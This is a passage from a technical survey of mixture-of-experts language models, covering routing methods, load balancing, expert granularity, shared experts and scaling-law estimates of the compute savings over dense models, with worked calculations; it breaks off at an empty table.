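Before the forecast was reversed, engineers fixed several problems left by Switch Transformer and GShard, including load balancing. In expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, each expert picks tokens, rather than each token picking experts. If a batch has 4,096 tokens and 64 experts, each expert might take the 64 tokens that score highest for it. Every expert then has exactly the same load, without a balancing penalty. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that the number of experts can also vary by token, so a hard token can get several.

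Expert choice does not end token dropping, because an easy or unlucky token may get no expert. It can also leak information about later words into a model that predicts the next word. If an expert picks the best tokens from a whole passage, whether it takes the fifth word depends on the words after it, which should not yet be available to the model. Krajewski and colleagues, who used expert choice in all their MoE models, followed a remedy from the original proposal and had each expert choose among tokens at the same position in 256 different passages. Clark and colleagues suspected a similar leak in S-BASE, which also rebalances many tokens together, and found that shuffling the tokens across chips beforehand stopped large models from going wrong.

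*ST-MoE* (2022) dealt with training runs that diverge. Its main tool is a second penalty on the router, the router z-loss. For each token, the penalty takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the expert scores, and squares it:

z-loss = average over tokens of (log Σ exp(sⱼ))²

Suppose all 64 experts score 0. The sum of the exponentials of their scores is 64, its natural logarithm is 4.2, and the square of that logarithm is about 17. If all of them score 20 instead, the square is about 584, although the router divides the token between the experts in the same way. The larger scores don't help the model here and cause numerical errors, so the penalty pushes them down. With the usual weight of 0.001, the two cases add 0.017 and 0.58 to the training objective. The z-loss removed the instability and slightly improved quality, which allowed the ST-MoE team to train a model with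 269 billion parameters. *OLMoE* (2024) repeated the test on a later open model and found fewer spikes and a lower loss, but training was about 2 percent slower.

*MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) then eliminated token dropping. In small models with 64 experts trained on 10 billion tokens, the experts lowered the loss by 0.15 with a capacity factor of 1 and by 0.26 with no dropping, enough to beat a dense model that does 2.8 times as much arithmetic. Dropping had a much smaller effect in the Switch runs by Fedus and colleagues, where very few tokens skipped a layer, so the harm evidently depends on how well the router balances its load.

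The usual way to keep every token was to give each expert room for as many tokens as the busiest one received, which more than doubled the arithmetic in the MoE layers of these models. Gale and colleagues instead combined the work of all the experts into one large matrix multiplication, divided into blocks of 128 by 128 numbers, and skipped the empty blocks. Each expert's room is rounded up only to the next multiple of 128 tokens, so an expert with 300 tokens gets room for 384. The multiplications ran at 98.6 percent of the speed of the standard routine for equal batches. For three model sizes, training reached the same loss 1.38, 1.37 and 1.18 times as fast as with the best token-dropping settings, and it was 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as training a dense model.

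These gains don't explain why the forecast failed, because Clark and colleagues had already used a capacity factor of 2, which limits token dropping, and S-BASE already balanced its experts well. None of this work tested whether the lead over dense models grows or shrinks with compute. In MegaBlocks, the saving was smallest for the largest model, because its weights took up so much memory that the chips had to work on smaller batches.

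### Smaller experts and a variable training length

Krajewski and colleagues, mostly at the University of Warsaw and the Polish institute IDEAS NCBR, changed the size of the experts and let the amount of training text vary. Their granularity, G, is the dense block's hidden width divided by one expert's, so earlier designs with full-sized experts have G = 1. In their main experiments, the MoE models had 64 times as many feed-forward weights as a dense model. At G = 1 this means 64 experts, of which each token uses one on average. At G = 16 it means 1,024 experts, each a sixteenth as wide, of which a token uses 16. The activation ratio stays at 1.6 percent and the experts do the same amount of arithmetic, but the router can combine them in far more ways. (DeepSeekMoE, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, split its experts in the same way at about the same time.)

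After more than 100 training runs, they fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens and N counts all the stored parameters outside the embeddings, not only the active ones. The floor c is the same for both kinds of model, since it belongs to the text. The other values are:

| | Model-size term | Data term | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE | (2.1/G^0.58 + 18.1) / N^0.115 | 30.8 / D^0.147 | 0.47 |
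| Dense | 16.3 / N^0.126 | 26.7 / D^0.127 | 0.47 |

Granularity affects only the first term, whose numerator falls from 20.2 at G = 1 to 18.5 at G = 16. Because loss falls so slowly with model size, this small reduction has the same effect as making the model 2.1 times as large. Infinitely fine experts would raise that factor only to 2.6, so G = 16 already gives most of the benefit.

Finer experts also make the router larger, since it needs a score for each one. In one small model the router at G = 64 had more weights than the token used in the rest of the network, and quality fell. In another, G = 8 gave the best loss for the time spent, because at G = 16 the cost of routing outweighed the gain. Larger models can afford finer experts, and the best value in the fit rises from 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 64 at 5 × 10²⁵. (Tian and colleagues later found a fixed optimum instead.)

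### One comparison worked through

One row of their results describes an MoE model with a billion active parameters and G = 16, trained on 28.9 billion tokens for 1.93 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Its predicted loss is 2.491. To find what a dense model would need, subtract the floor of 0.47, which leaves 2.021 for the model-size and data terms together. The cheapest dense run splits this almost evenly between them:

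1. 16.3 / N^0.126 = 1.014 gives 3.7 billion parameters.
2. 26.7 / D^0.127 = 1.007 gives 162 billion tokens.
3. Six times their product is 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

The compute multiplier is therefore about 19. This calculation gives 28 for the largest model in the same results, with a trillion active parameters and 4.97 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Krajewski and colleagues report a steeper rise, from 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to more than 40 above 10²⁵. Rounding in the published coefficients could account for much of the difference, because a 1 percent change in the reducible loss changes the dense budget by about 17 percent.

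The direction of the result is more believable than its size. No run used more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the largest dense model had 85 million parameters, so the figure for 10²⁵ FLOPs extrapolates by more than five orders of magnitude. The rate of growth depends on the gap between the two data exponents, 0.147 and 0.127, and that gap is uncertain. Leaving out the best fifth of the MoE runs lowers the 0.147 to 0.140, and a smaller set of models with 16 times the feed-forward weights gave 0.169.

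The dense models may also have had a poor learning rate. Krajewski and colleagues used a peak of 0.0002 for every run. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much the same group, gives a formula for the best rate based on model size and number of experts. By that formula, the best rate is about 0.0017 for a dense model with 85 million parameters and 0.0006 for an MoE model with the same active size and 64 experts. Both are higher than 0.0002, but the dense model was further from its best rate, which would inflate the multiplier. Tian and colleagues, who tuned the two designs separately, found a multiplier of about 7 for a sparse model at 10²² FLOPs, which seems a better guide than 20.

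### How far the setup explains the reversal

The cleanest evidence comes from the 2025 study by Ludziejewski and colleagues, because it used an old design. They trained over 280 models, and the MoE ones used ordinary Switch layers, with full-sized experts and one expert per token. The main addition to the 2021 recipe was the z-loss. They varied the training length and chose the best split between parameters and tokens for each compute budget. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best dense model trained on 9.7 billion tokens and the best 32-expert model on 24.9 billion, so no single token count would suit both. The compute advantage over dense models grew with compute and with the number of experts, so the forecast fails even without small experts or a new kind of router.

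The coefficients of Krajewski and colleagues also imply that the lead widens even with full-sized experts (G = 1). Repeating the worked comparison at that setting gives a multiplier of about 11 at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and nearly 15 at 5 × 10²⁵. Granularity adds a further factor of roughly two, and somewhat more at the largest budgets.

Their explanation of what had gone wrong is less convincing, because their fit doesn't support it. They argue that with a fixed training length and ever larger models, dense models must eventually overtake MoE, as Clark and colleagues had predicted. But at 130 billion tokens the fit's data term is 0.72 for MoE and 1.04 for dense, a gap of 0.32 in favour of MoE, while the dense model's advantage in the other term never exceeds 0.05. On these numbers MoE has the lower predicted loss at every size, even at G = 1, which contradicts the forecast and leaves the decline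 that Clark and colleagues had measured unexplained.

Ludziejewski and colleagues give a better account, which accepts both results. Their law keeps the interaction term from 2022, so the benefit of experts shrinks as models grow on a fixed amount of text. It adds a matching term for data, so the benefit grows as a model of fixed size is trained on more text. On this reading, the 2022 measurements were sound, but it was a mistake to extend them to models that laboratories would train on much more text. If a laboratory ran out of new text, the conditions of the 2022 study would apply again, and the benefit might shrink as its models grew.

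Router design partly determined how the gain scales. In the 2022 study, changing only the router, from HASH to S-BASE, moved the cutoff from 83 to 937 billion parameters. Those numbers are fragile, but S-BASE clearly lost less of its advantage with size than HASH did. Clark and colleagues named a router with no interaction term as the goal for later research. But the change from a shrinking lead to a growing one came mostly from measuring the same kind of model under better conditions, so it shouldn't count as architectural progress. The architectural improvement is the factor of about two from smaller experts, because that figure compares an older and a newer MoE design at equal compute.

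## 2024: Smaller experts and shared experts

At the start of 2024, the best-known open MoE model, Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, still had a few large experts. In every layer, eight full-sized feed-forward blocks replace the usual one, and the router picks two. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) gives the model's size as 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Eight separate 7-billion-parameter models would total 56 billion, but Mixtral's experts share one set of attention weights. Mixtral's activation ratio is 25 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for GLaM.

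Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that had specialised by subject and found almost none. In the layers they examined, the router divided physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the eight experts in similar proportions. Routing depended more on the form of the text. For example, the router kept sending indentation in code to the same experts.

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that experts specialise poorly in models with only 8 or 16 of them. Each expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of token, and several learn the same common knowledge because tokens routed to different experts require it. DeepSeekMoE uses smaller experts to address the first problem and shared experts to address the second.

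### Splitting the experts

The first remedy divides each expert into m smaller ones and routes each token to m times as many. The hidden units of a feed-forward block don't interact, so a block with a hidden width of 4,000 can be split into four blocks of width 1,000 whose outputs add up to exactly the original output. Any benefit therefore comes from letting the router choose the smaller experts separately.

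Dai and colleagues illustrate this with 16 experts, each split into four:

| | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Experts available | 16 | 64 |
| Size of each, relative to a standard block | 1 | ¼ |
| Experts used per token | 2 | 8 |
| Activation ratio | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Feed-forward computation per token, in standard blocks | 2 | 2 |
| Possible combinations | 120 | 4,426,165,368 |

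The first count is the number of ways to pick 2 experts out of 16, which is 16 × 15 / 2, and the second is the number of ways to pick 8 out of 64. The original 120 pairs are still available, because the router can pick all four quarters of both experts in a pair. The only extra arithmetic is in the router, which now scores 64 experts instead of 16.

*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) argues from theory that finer-grained experts make an MoE layer more expressive. But later experiments showed that the number of possible combinations of experts is a poor predictor of how much a model will improve.

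### Setting one expert aside for every token

The second remedy is the shared expert, which processes every token. If it learns what all tokens need, such as basic grammar, the other experts no longer have to store their own copies. To keep the computation constant, the router picks one fewer of the other experts. In the smallest DeepSeekMoE model, each token uses the shared expert and 7 of the 63 others. Dai and colleagues credit Rajbhandari and colleagues with a 2022 prototype of the shared expert, designed for engineering reasons.

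They tested the two changes one after the other, keeping total and active parameters the same. They began with 16 full-sized experts, 2 of them active. Turning one of the 16 into a shared expert improved results on most benchmarks. Splitting each expert into two, and then into four, improved overall results further each time. With 64 small experts, the number of shared ones hardly affected the loss, which was 1.808 with one, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four.

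None of the models in these tests had small experts without a shared one. Dai and colleagues did switch off the shared expert in a trained model and let each token use one more routed expert instead, and the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This doesn't support their conclusion that routed experts can't replace a shared one, because the model had trained for 100 billion tokens with the shared expert always on and was bound to do worse without it. A model that never had a shared expert might have learned to do just as well.

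### DeepSeekMoE against the coarser design

The best evidence for the new design comes from small models that Dai and colleagues trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. All the standard MoE models had about 2 billion parameters. The one they call GShard uses the original GShard's top-2 routing, but it has 16 experts in every layer, while the original had up to 2,048 in every second layer.

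| Model | Trillion FLOPs per 2,000 tokens | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Switch, 1 of 16 experts | 2.9 | 1.881 |
| GShard, 2 of 16 experts | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| Dense with 16 times the feed-forward weights | 24.6 | 1.806 |

DeepSeekMoE matched the enlarged GShard model with 4.3 trillion FLOPs instead of 5.8, so the multiplier between the older and the newer MoE design was about 1.35. It also stored a third fewer expert weights. The multiplier is approximate because Dai and colleagues improved the coarse model only by enlarging its experts, and training it for longer might have taken less compute. Still, 1.35 is plausible, given that the fit by Krajewski and colleagues gives a factor of about two for experts a sixteenth of the standard size.

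In another run, they halved the number of small experts each token used, and the model still did better than GShard. By the figures in the table, it needed about 2.9 trillion FLOPs, a third less than GShard. But this model was also sparser, and sparsity alone had already saved nearly as much, since Switch came within 0.014 of GShard's loss with the same 2.9 trillion FLOPs. The 1.35 is therefore a cleaner measure of what small and shared experts add.

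The advantage persisted in larger models. A DeepSeekMoE model with 13.3 billion parameters beat an enlarged GShard model with 19.8 billion on eight of ten benchmarks. At around 140 billion parameters and nearly equal compute, DeepSeekMoE's loss was 1.876 and GShard's was 1.961, a gap of 4.3 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in the small models. The largest DeepSeekMoE model used smaller experts, an eighth of the standard size, which may explain the wider gap. Both large models were also still early in training, after 245 billion tokens.

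### Comparisons with dense models

The last row of the table of small models shows a much larger saving, with DeepSeekMoE almost matching a dense model that had all its feed-forward weights active while using 5.7 times less computation. Dai and colleagues treat that dense model as the upper limit for any MoE model of the same total size, so they conclude that DeepSeekMoE had nearly reached the limit at this scale. But the dense model is a weak baseline for measuring compute savings. It has only nine layers, with very wide feed-forward blocks and little attention, and an engineer designing a dense model to use 24.6 trillion FLOPs would choose a more balanced shape.

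Dai and colleagues ran a more realistic test with DeepSeekMoE 16B, which has 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Each token uses two shared experts and 6 of 64 routed ones. They compared it with DeepSeek 7B, the company's own dense model, after training both on 2 trillion tokens from the same corpus. DeepSeekMoE 16B needed 40.5 percent of the computation, so the dense model needed about 2.5 times as much. DeepSeekMoE 16B also had a slightly lower loss on the Pile, at 0.74 bits per byte against 0.75. Loss measured in bits per byte doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

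The MoE model scored higher than the dense model on factual questions (64.8 against 59.7 on TriviaQA) but lower on multiple-choice exams (45.0 against 48.2 on MMLU). Dai and colleagues attribute the lower exam scores to the MoE model's smaller attention layers, which had 0.5 billion parameters against the dense model's 2.5 billion. They had seen a similar weakness in a dense model with reduced attention. If they are right, cutting attention provided part of the compute saving, alongside the experts, but lowered the exam scores.

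In the third comparison, DeepSeekMoE 145B did about as well as the dense DeepSeek 67B with 28.5 percent of the computation, a ratio of 3.5. A version that used half as many experts did so with 18.2 percent, a ratio of 5.5. But the dense model was trained on 245 billion tokens, which is under four per parameter, when roughly 20 to 30 would be efficient. A smaller dense model trained on more text would have made better use of the same compute. The rise in the ratio from 2.5 to 3.5 is therefore poor evidence that the compute advantage grows with scale.

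### From DeepSeek-V2 to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek then used the design in its main models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V2 at 236 billion parameters, with 21 billion active. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly three times as many total parameters but less than twice as many active ones, so it is sparser.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all but the first three of V3's 61 layers have one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and each token uses eight of the routed ones. The activation ratio of the routed experts is 3.1 percent, the same as GLaM's, but the experts are far smaller. A Mixtral expert's hidden width is 3.5 times the length of a token's vector. A V3 expert's hidden width is 2,048, less than a third of the vector's length of 7,168. There are about 410 trillion ways to pick 8 experts out of 256.

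The router can't choose some of these. V3 spreads each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and sending a token to many machines is slow. The router therefore adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine, keeps the four machines with the highest totals, and picks the eight experts from those. DeepSeek-V2 similarly limited the number of devices each token could be sent to.

Shared experts made up a quarter of the experts each token used in DeepSeekMoE 16B and 145B, but one in nine in DeepSeek-V3.

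### Balancing with an adjustable bias

Small experts make balancing harder because there are more of them to keep in use, and DeepSeek's models had accumulated several balancing penalties. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes one for balance between experts, another for balance between devices and a third for communication. Like any balancing penalty, they can make the model worse.

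Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the penalty with a number bᵢ for each expert, which starts at zero. Training then works as follows:

1. For each token, the router computes a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for every expert and picks the experts with the k highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ.
2. The layer weights the outputs of the chosen experts by their original scores, without the bias.
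3. After each batch, the program counts the tokens cᵢ that each expert received and compares them with the average, c̄. It then sets bᵢ to bᵢ + u × sign(c̄ − cᵢ), where u is usually 0.001.

The bias of an expert with more than its share of tokens therefore falls by 0.001 per batch, and the bias of one with less rises by 0.001, however large the imbalance. Suppose each token uses one expert, and a token scores 0.62 for expert A and 0.60 for expert B. If A has received too many tokens for 15 batches and B too few, their biases are −0.015 and +0.015. The adjusted scores are 0.605 and 0.615, so the token goes to B. A token that scores 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B still goes to A. The first tokens to move are those with close scores, for which the choice of expert matters least.

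Wang and colleagues tried making the step proportional to the imbalance, which balanced the load slightly better but didn't improve quality. With u set to 0.0001, the biases changed too slowly early in training, and with u at 0.01, they fluctuated later.

The update uses the load from the previous batch because the load in the current text would leak information about later words, as expert choice does. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 2 of 16 experts per token, expert choice can leak more than 2 × log₂ 7, or 5.6 bits, per token in each layer. Over nine layers that adds up to about 50 bits, and 15 are enough to identify a token in a vocabulary of 32,000. When they had experts choose tokens within short stretches of text, the loss fell by a suspiciously large 10 percent, and shuffling the tokens removed most of the drop.

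They compared the bias method with an ordinary penalty in two models built on DeepSeekMoE:

| Total parameters | Method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's excess over an even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Penalty | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Penalty | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

Balance improved greatly, but quality improved by only 0.006 in loss, about a tenth of the gap between DeepSeekMoE and GShard in the small models. With the older softmax scores, which sum to one across the experts, the perplexities were nearly identical at 9.599 and 9.604.

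DeepSeek repeated the comparison with a 229-billion-parameter model trained on 578 billion tokens. The bias method lowered the loss on the Pile from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte and raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3. The MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2, but the bias method did better on most of the other benchmarks.

A further experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* showed that these gains came from balancing the experts' use over more text, and that removing the penalty added nothing measurable. DeepSeek's usual penalty balances use within each sequence of text, so a page of computer code has to use all the experts about equally. The bias method balances use only over a whole batch, so code can go mostly to some experts and poetry to others. To compare them, DeepSeek tried a penalty that also worked over the whole batch. In 1-billion-parameter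 models, the loss was 2.258 with the sequence penalty and 2.253 with either the batch penalty or the bias. In 3-billion-parameter models, it was 2.085 with the sequence penalty and 2.080 with either of the others.

*Demons in the Detail* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that models of up to 43 billion parameters did better when the penalty covered the global batch than when it covered only the portion on each chip. The bias method also did much better when it counted load over the global batch. Experts specialised more by subject under global balancing. Mixtral's lack of specialisation might therefore have had as much to do with how its developers balanced the load as with the size of its experts.

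V3 uses the bias method with a very weak sequence penalty, and DeepSeek reports that no token skipped its assigned experts during training. The older penalty method is still used elsewhere, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes it as a standard remedy.

### OLMoE's controlled experiments

*OLMoE*, from the Allen Institute for AI and partners, independently tests several of DeepSeek's claims. The team released its data, code and training logs, and generally changed one setting at a time.

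They first trained a dense model and an MoE model with the same recipe on 130 billion tokens. Both had 1.3 billion active parameters. The MoE model had 6.9 billion parameters in total and used 8 of 64 experts per token, with no shared expert. It reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens, and therefore about a third of the FLOPs.

The saving in time was smaller because storing and updating the extra weights slowed the MoE model to 23,600 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 37,500 for the dense model. As a result, the MoE model reached the same performance only about twice as fast. The team expected better software to narrow the speed difference.

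The compute multiplier of 3 is probably a little high, because the dense model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, well above the efficient ratio. A larger dense model could have reached the same loss with less compute.

The team then varied the size of the experts while holding total and active parameters constant:

| Experts | Used per token | Size relative to the dense block | Combinations | Gain over the previous row |
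|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | – |
| 32 | 4 | ¼ | 35,960 | about 10% |
| 64 | 8 | ⅛ | 4.4 billion | 1–2% |

The first step raised HellaSwag and MMLU scores by about 10 percent. The second multiplied the number of possible expert combinations by more than 100,000 but improved scores very little, so the huge numbers in DeepSeek's example don't mean better quality.

This result agrees with DeepSeek's better than it may seem to. The small models of Dai and colleagues kept improving as experts shrank, but they stopped at a quarter of the standard size, which is where the gains in OLMoE became small. The formula of Krajewski and colleagues has the same shape: going from full-sized experts to quarter-sized ones removes nearly four times as much loss as going from a quarter to an eighth. It also recommends 256 experts for OLMoE's training budget. The team kept 64, partly because the formula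 assumes compute-optimal training and they planned to train for far longer. (Scaling studies in 2025 looked for the best size more systematically.)

### The disagreement over shared experts

The OLMoE team also compared a model that used 4 of 32 experts with one that used a shared expert and 3 of 31 others. The model with the shared expert performed slightly worse, and the team left shared experts out of the final model.

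They suggested that a shared expert makes the model less flexible because it cuts the number of possible combinations of experts from 35,960 to 4,495. This can't explain why their result differs from DeepSeek's, because the shared expert in the test by Dai and colleagues cut the combinations by the same proportion, from 120 to 15, and the model improved.

The size of the experts is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek introduced its shared expert among 16 full-sized experts, where each token used only two, and both might have needed the same common knowledge. With four or eight small experts per token, the router can already use a few of them for common knowledge, as far as the balancing penalty allows. The difference may also be due to chance, since it was small in OLMoE and each group made essentially one comparison.

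Other evidence for shared experts comes from rather different settings. *FineRMoE* (2026) reports that removing the shared expert badly slowed learning in a model with fine-grained experts. But its developers had converted that model from a trained dense model, then trained it on another 10 billion tokens. The version with a shared expert started from a much lower loss, so the shared expert may mainly have helped preserve what the dense model had already learned.

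*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) describes a test in which small networks learned to imitate one layer of a 70-million-parameter model. When half of the active units were shared, the unexplained part of the layer's output fell from 3.0 to 2.3 percent. *On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that shared experts let a model learn from fewer examples.

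None of these tests involved training a large language model from scratch, and results from such training remained mixed in 2025 and 2026. OLMoE's experiment is more relevant to laboratories than DeepSeek's because both models it compared had small experts. A shared expert seems to make little difference to a modern design, and most of DeepSeekMoE's advantage over GShard probably came from splitting the experts.

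### Controlled runs and finished models

The largest savings that people associate with these models come from comparing finished products, whose training data differed:

| MoE model | Compared with | Same training data | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, 2 billion parameters | Coarser MoE model | Yes | 1.35 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | DeepSeek 7B, dense | Yes | 2.5 |
| OLMoE test model | Dense test model | Yes | 3 |
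| Mixtral | Llama 2 70B, dense | No | 5, by active parameters |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B, dense | No | 10, by FLOPs per token |

Mixtral matched or beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks with a fifth of the active parameters. But Mistral's dense model had a similar advantage. Mistral 7B scored 12.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Llama 2 70B, which is ten times as large, scored 13.8. Mistral evidently had better data or a better training method, and Jiang and colleagues did not train a dense model on Mixtral's data to measure how much the experts added.

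The two effects can be separated for DeepSeekMoE 16B. It scored 26.8 on HumanEval, compared with 14.6 for Meta's dense Llama 2 7B. DeepSeek's own dense 7B model scored 26.2, so nearly all of the lead over Llama 2 came from the training data, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

Training data can also matter more than architecture. In the OLMoE team's evaluations, DCLM-1B, a dense model with 1.4 billion parameters and carefully filtered training text, scored 48.5 on MMLU, while DeepSeekMoE 16B scored 45.5 with twice as many active parameters. The finished OLMoE model scored 54.1, but it trained on 5 trillion tokens, including much of the same filtered text, so its lead over DeepSeekMoE doesn't show that leaving out shared experts is better.

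DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, including MMLU (87.1 against 84.4) and MATH (61.6 against 49.0), with about a tenth of the computation per token. Llama, a dense model, was slightly ahead on the Pile, the measure closest to training loss, at 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming in V3's training text, which would raise some of these scores whatever the architecture. It published no dense model trained on the same data, so the factor of ten can't be used as a compute multiplier for V3's experts.

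## 2025: Scaling laws for how sparse a model should be

The activation ratio of leading open MoE models fell from 25 percent in Mixtral to 3.1 percent in DeepSeek-V3 within about a year. The scaling laws of the time were little help in deciding how far to go, because Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same amount of text and Krajewski and colleagues had mostly kept the ratio at 1.6 percent. In 2025, groups at Apple, Ant Group and Moonshot AI trained series of models that differed mainly in sparsity. All three found that sparser models reached a lower loss for the same compute, but their results differ on how quickly the benefit shrinks as sparsity increases.

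### Loss at equal compute

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, asked whether a fixed training budget is better used for more stored weights or for more computation per token. The group, from Apple and MIT, trained models at five budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with activation ratios from 100 percent (a dense model) down to 2 percent. They define sparsity as the share of experts a token doesn't use, so an activation ratio of 2 percent is a sparsity of 98 percent. At each budget they also varied the models' total size, training larger models on fewer tokens to keep compute constant.

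They then fitted a smooth surface to the losses at each budget, as a function of total size and activation ratio. At a given ratio, the loss follows a U-shaped curve as total size increases, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to fit the text well and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. The lowest point of the curve is the best size for that ratio.

At every budget, this lowest point dropped as models became sparser. The best total size rose, and the best active size fell. The table shows the best sizes that Abnar and colleagues found at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

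| Activation ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (dense) | 660 million | 0.7 billion | 25 billion | 1 |
| 25% | 550 million | 1.8 billion | 30 billion | 2.2 |
| 10% | 450 million | 3.2 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 |
| 5% | 340 million | 5.0 billion | 49 billion | 4.8 |
| 2% | 260 million | 9.6 billion | 63 billion | 7 |

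The multipliers come from the formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their losses. With N for total parameters, D for tokens and A for the activation ratio, it is

L = 16,612/N^0.5962 + 5,456/D^0.3954 + 0.4598 A^0.1666 + 17.26/(A^0.1603 N^0.1595) + 0.94

The two exponents in the fourth term are nearly equal, so that term depends roughly on A × N, which approximates the number of active parameters. For the model with a 10 percent ratio, the five terms are 0.04, 0.36, 0.31, 0.76 and 0.94, which sum to a loss of 2.41. With A set to 1, the formula gives the same loss for a dense model with 1.35 billion parameters and 41 billion tokens. Training that model takes about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the multiplier is 3.3.

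The multiplier of 7 is the least certain. Abnar and colleagues left the 2 percent models out of the fit so they could test the formula on them, and it explained only 68 percent of the variation in their losses, compared with 99 percent for the models it was fitted to. They also used the same batch size for every model, which may have put the sparse models at a disadvantage, because MoE models tend to do best with larger batches than dense ones.

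Loss fell with increasing sparsity at about the same rate at a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs as at 3 × 10¹⁹. At larger budgets, the same drop in loss takes a larger proportional increase in compute, so a constant gap in loss implies a growing compute-efficiency multiplier.

### When the total size is fixed

These results assume no limit on a sparser model's total number of parameters. If the total is fixed, making the model sparser leaves fewer active parameters, and past some point the loss rises again. The best ratio then depends on both the model's size and the budget.

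Larger models should be sparser. With a fixed compute budget, a large dense model can train on only a little text because it uses so much computation per token. Lowering the activation ratio lets a model of the same size train on more. Small models already use little computation per token, and below about 500 million total parameters, dense models did best at most of the compute budgets that Abnar and colleagues tried.

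For a model of fixed size, by contrast, the best sparsity falls as the compute budget grows. The model can already train on plenty of text, so the extra compute is better spent on using more of its weights for each token. The paper's discussion section reverses this trend, but its fitted surfaces and appendix support the version here. A laboratory short of memory may therefore want a less sparse model than one short only of compute.

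### Ant Group's architecture study

Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured the compute multiplier directly. They started from a design in which each token used two of 64 experts, plus one shared expert. They then changed one feature at a time, mostly at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. They trained each model on more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, because laboratories usually train models past the compute-optimal point.

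To vary the activation ratio, they increased the total number of experts from 2 to 256 and kept the number and size of the active experts fixed, so the computation per token stayed the same. At every budget, loss fell with each increase in the total number of experts, down to the lowest ratio of 0.8 percent.

Expert size had a different effect. Tian and colleagues increased the number of experts from 64 to 512 and shrank each one in proportion, which kept the activation ratio and the computation constant. As the experts got smaller, loss fell and then rose. It was lowest at a granularity of about 12, which by their definition means an expert's hidden width is a sixth of the length of a token's vector. The best granularity hardly changed between compute budgets.

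They also replaced some of the active routed experts with shared ones. Having a few shared experts was usually slightly better than having none, and having many was worse than either. The best proportion of shared experts was one in six active experts up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and one in twelve above that. They recommend a single shared expert for large models. Replacing the first few MoE layers with dense ones made little difference.

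The split between attention and feed-forward computation also mattered little. Models did best when attention used 30 to 40 percent of the FLOPs, but anything from 20 to 50 percent gave similar results. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the best share for the experts rises with the training budget, but more slowly in sparser models.

Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, studied the same trade-off with more than 670 models, all of which used 8 of 288 experts per token. Loss was nearly flat when a model had between 18 and 25 total parameters for each active one. This range does not show a limit on useful sparsity, because the number of experts never changed. The models differed in how much of the active network consisted of experts, and the flat range corresponds to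 a share of about 55 to 77 percent.

Wan and colleagues also found that as budgets grew, a wider range of vector lengths kept the loss within 0.1 percent of the best. Carefully tuning a model's proportions therefore helps less at large scale.

### The multiplier formula

Tian and colleagues combined their results in one formula. One of its constants is so large that it has no practical effect, and without it the formula becomes

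multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^p

p = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²

A is the activation ratio, C the compute budget and G the granularity. The paper writes both logarithms without a base, but only base ten for compute and base two for granularity reproduce its published result. Take a model with a 3.1 percent ratio and a granularity of 12, trained with 10²² FLOPs:

1. The compute part of the exponent is 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444.
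2. The logarithm of 12 to base two is 3.585, so the granularity part is −0.117 × 3.585 + 0.0167 × 3.585² = −0.205.
3. The exponent p is therefore −0.649.
4. The multiplier is (0.031 + 0.0163)^−0.649, or about 7.2.

Repeating the calculation for other ratios gives the value of each halving:

| Activation ratio | Multiplier at 10²² FLOPs | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
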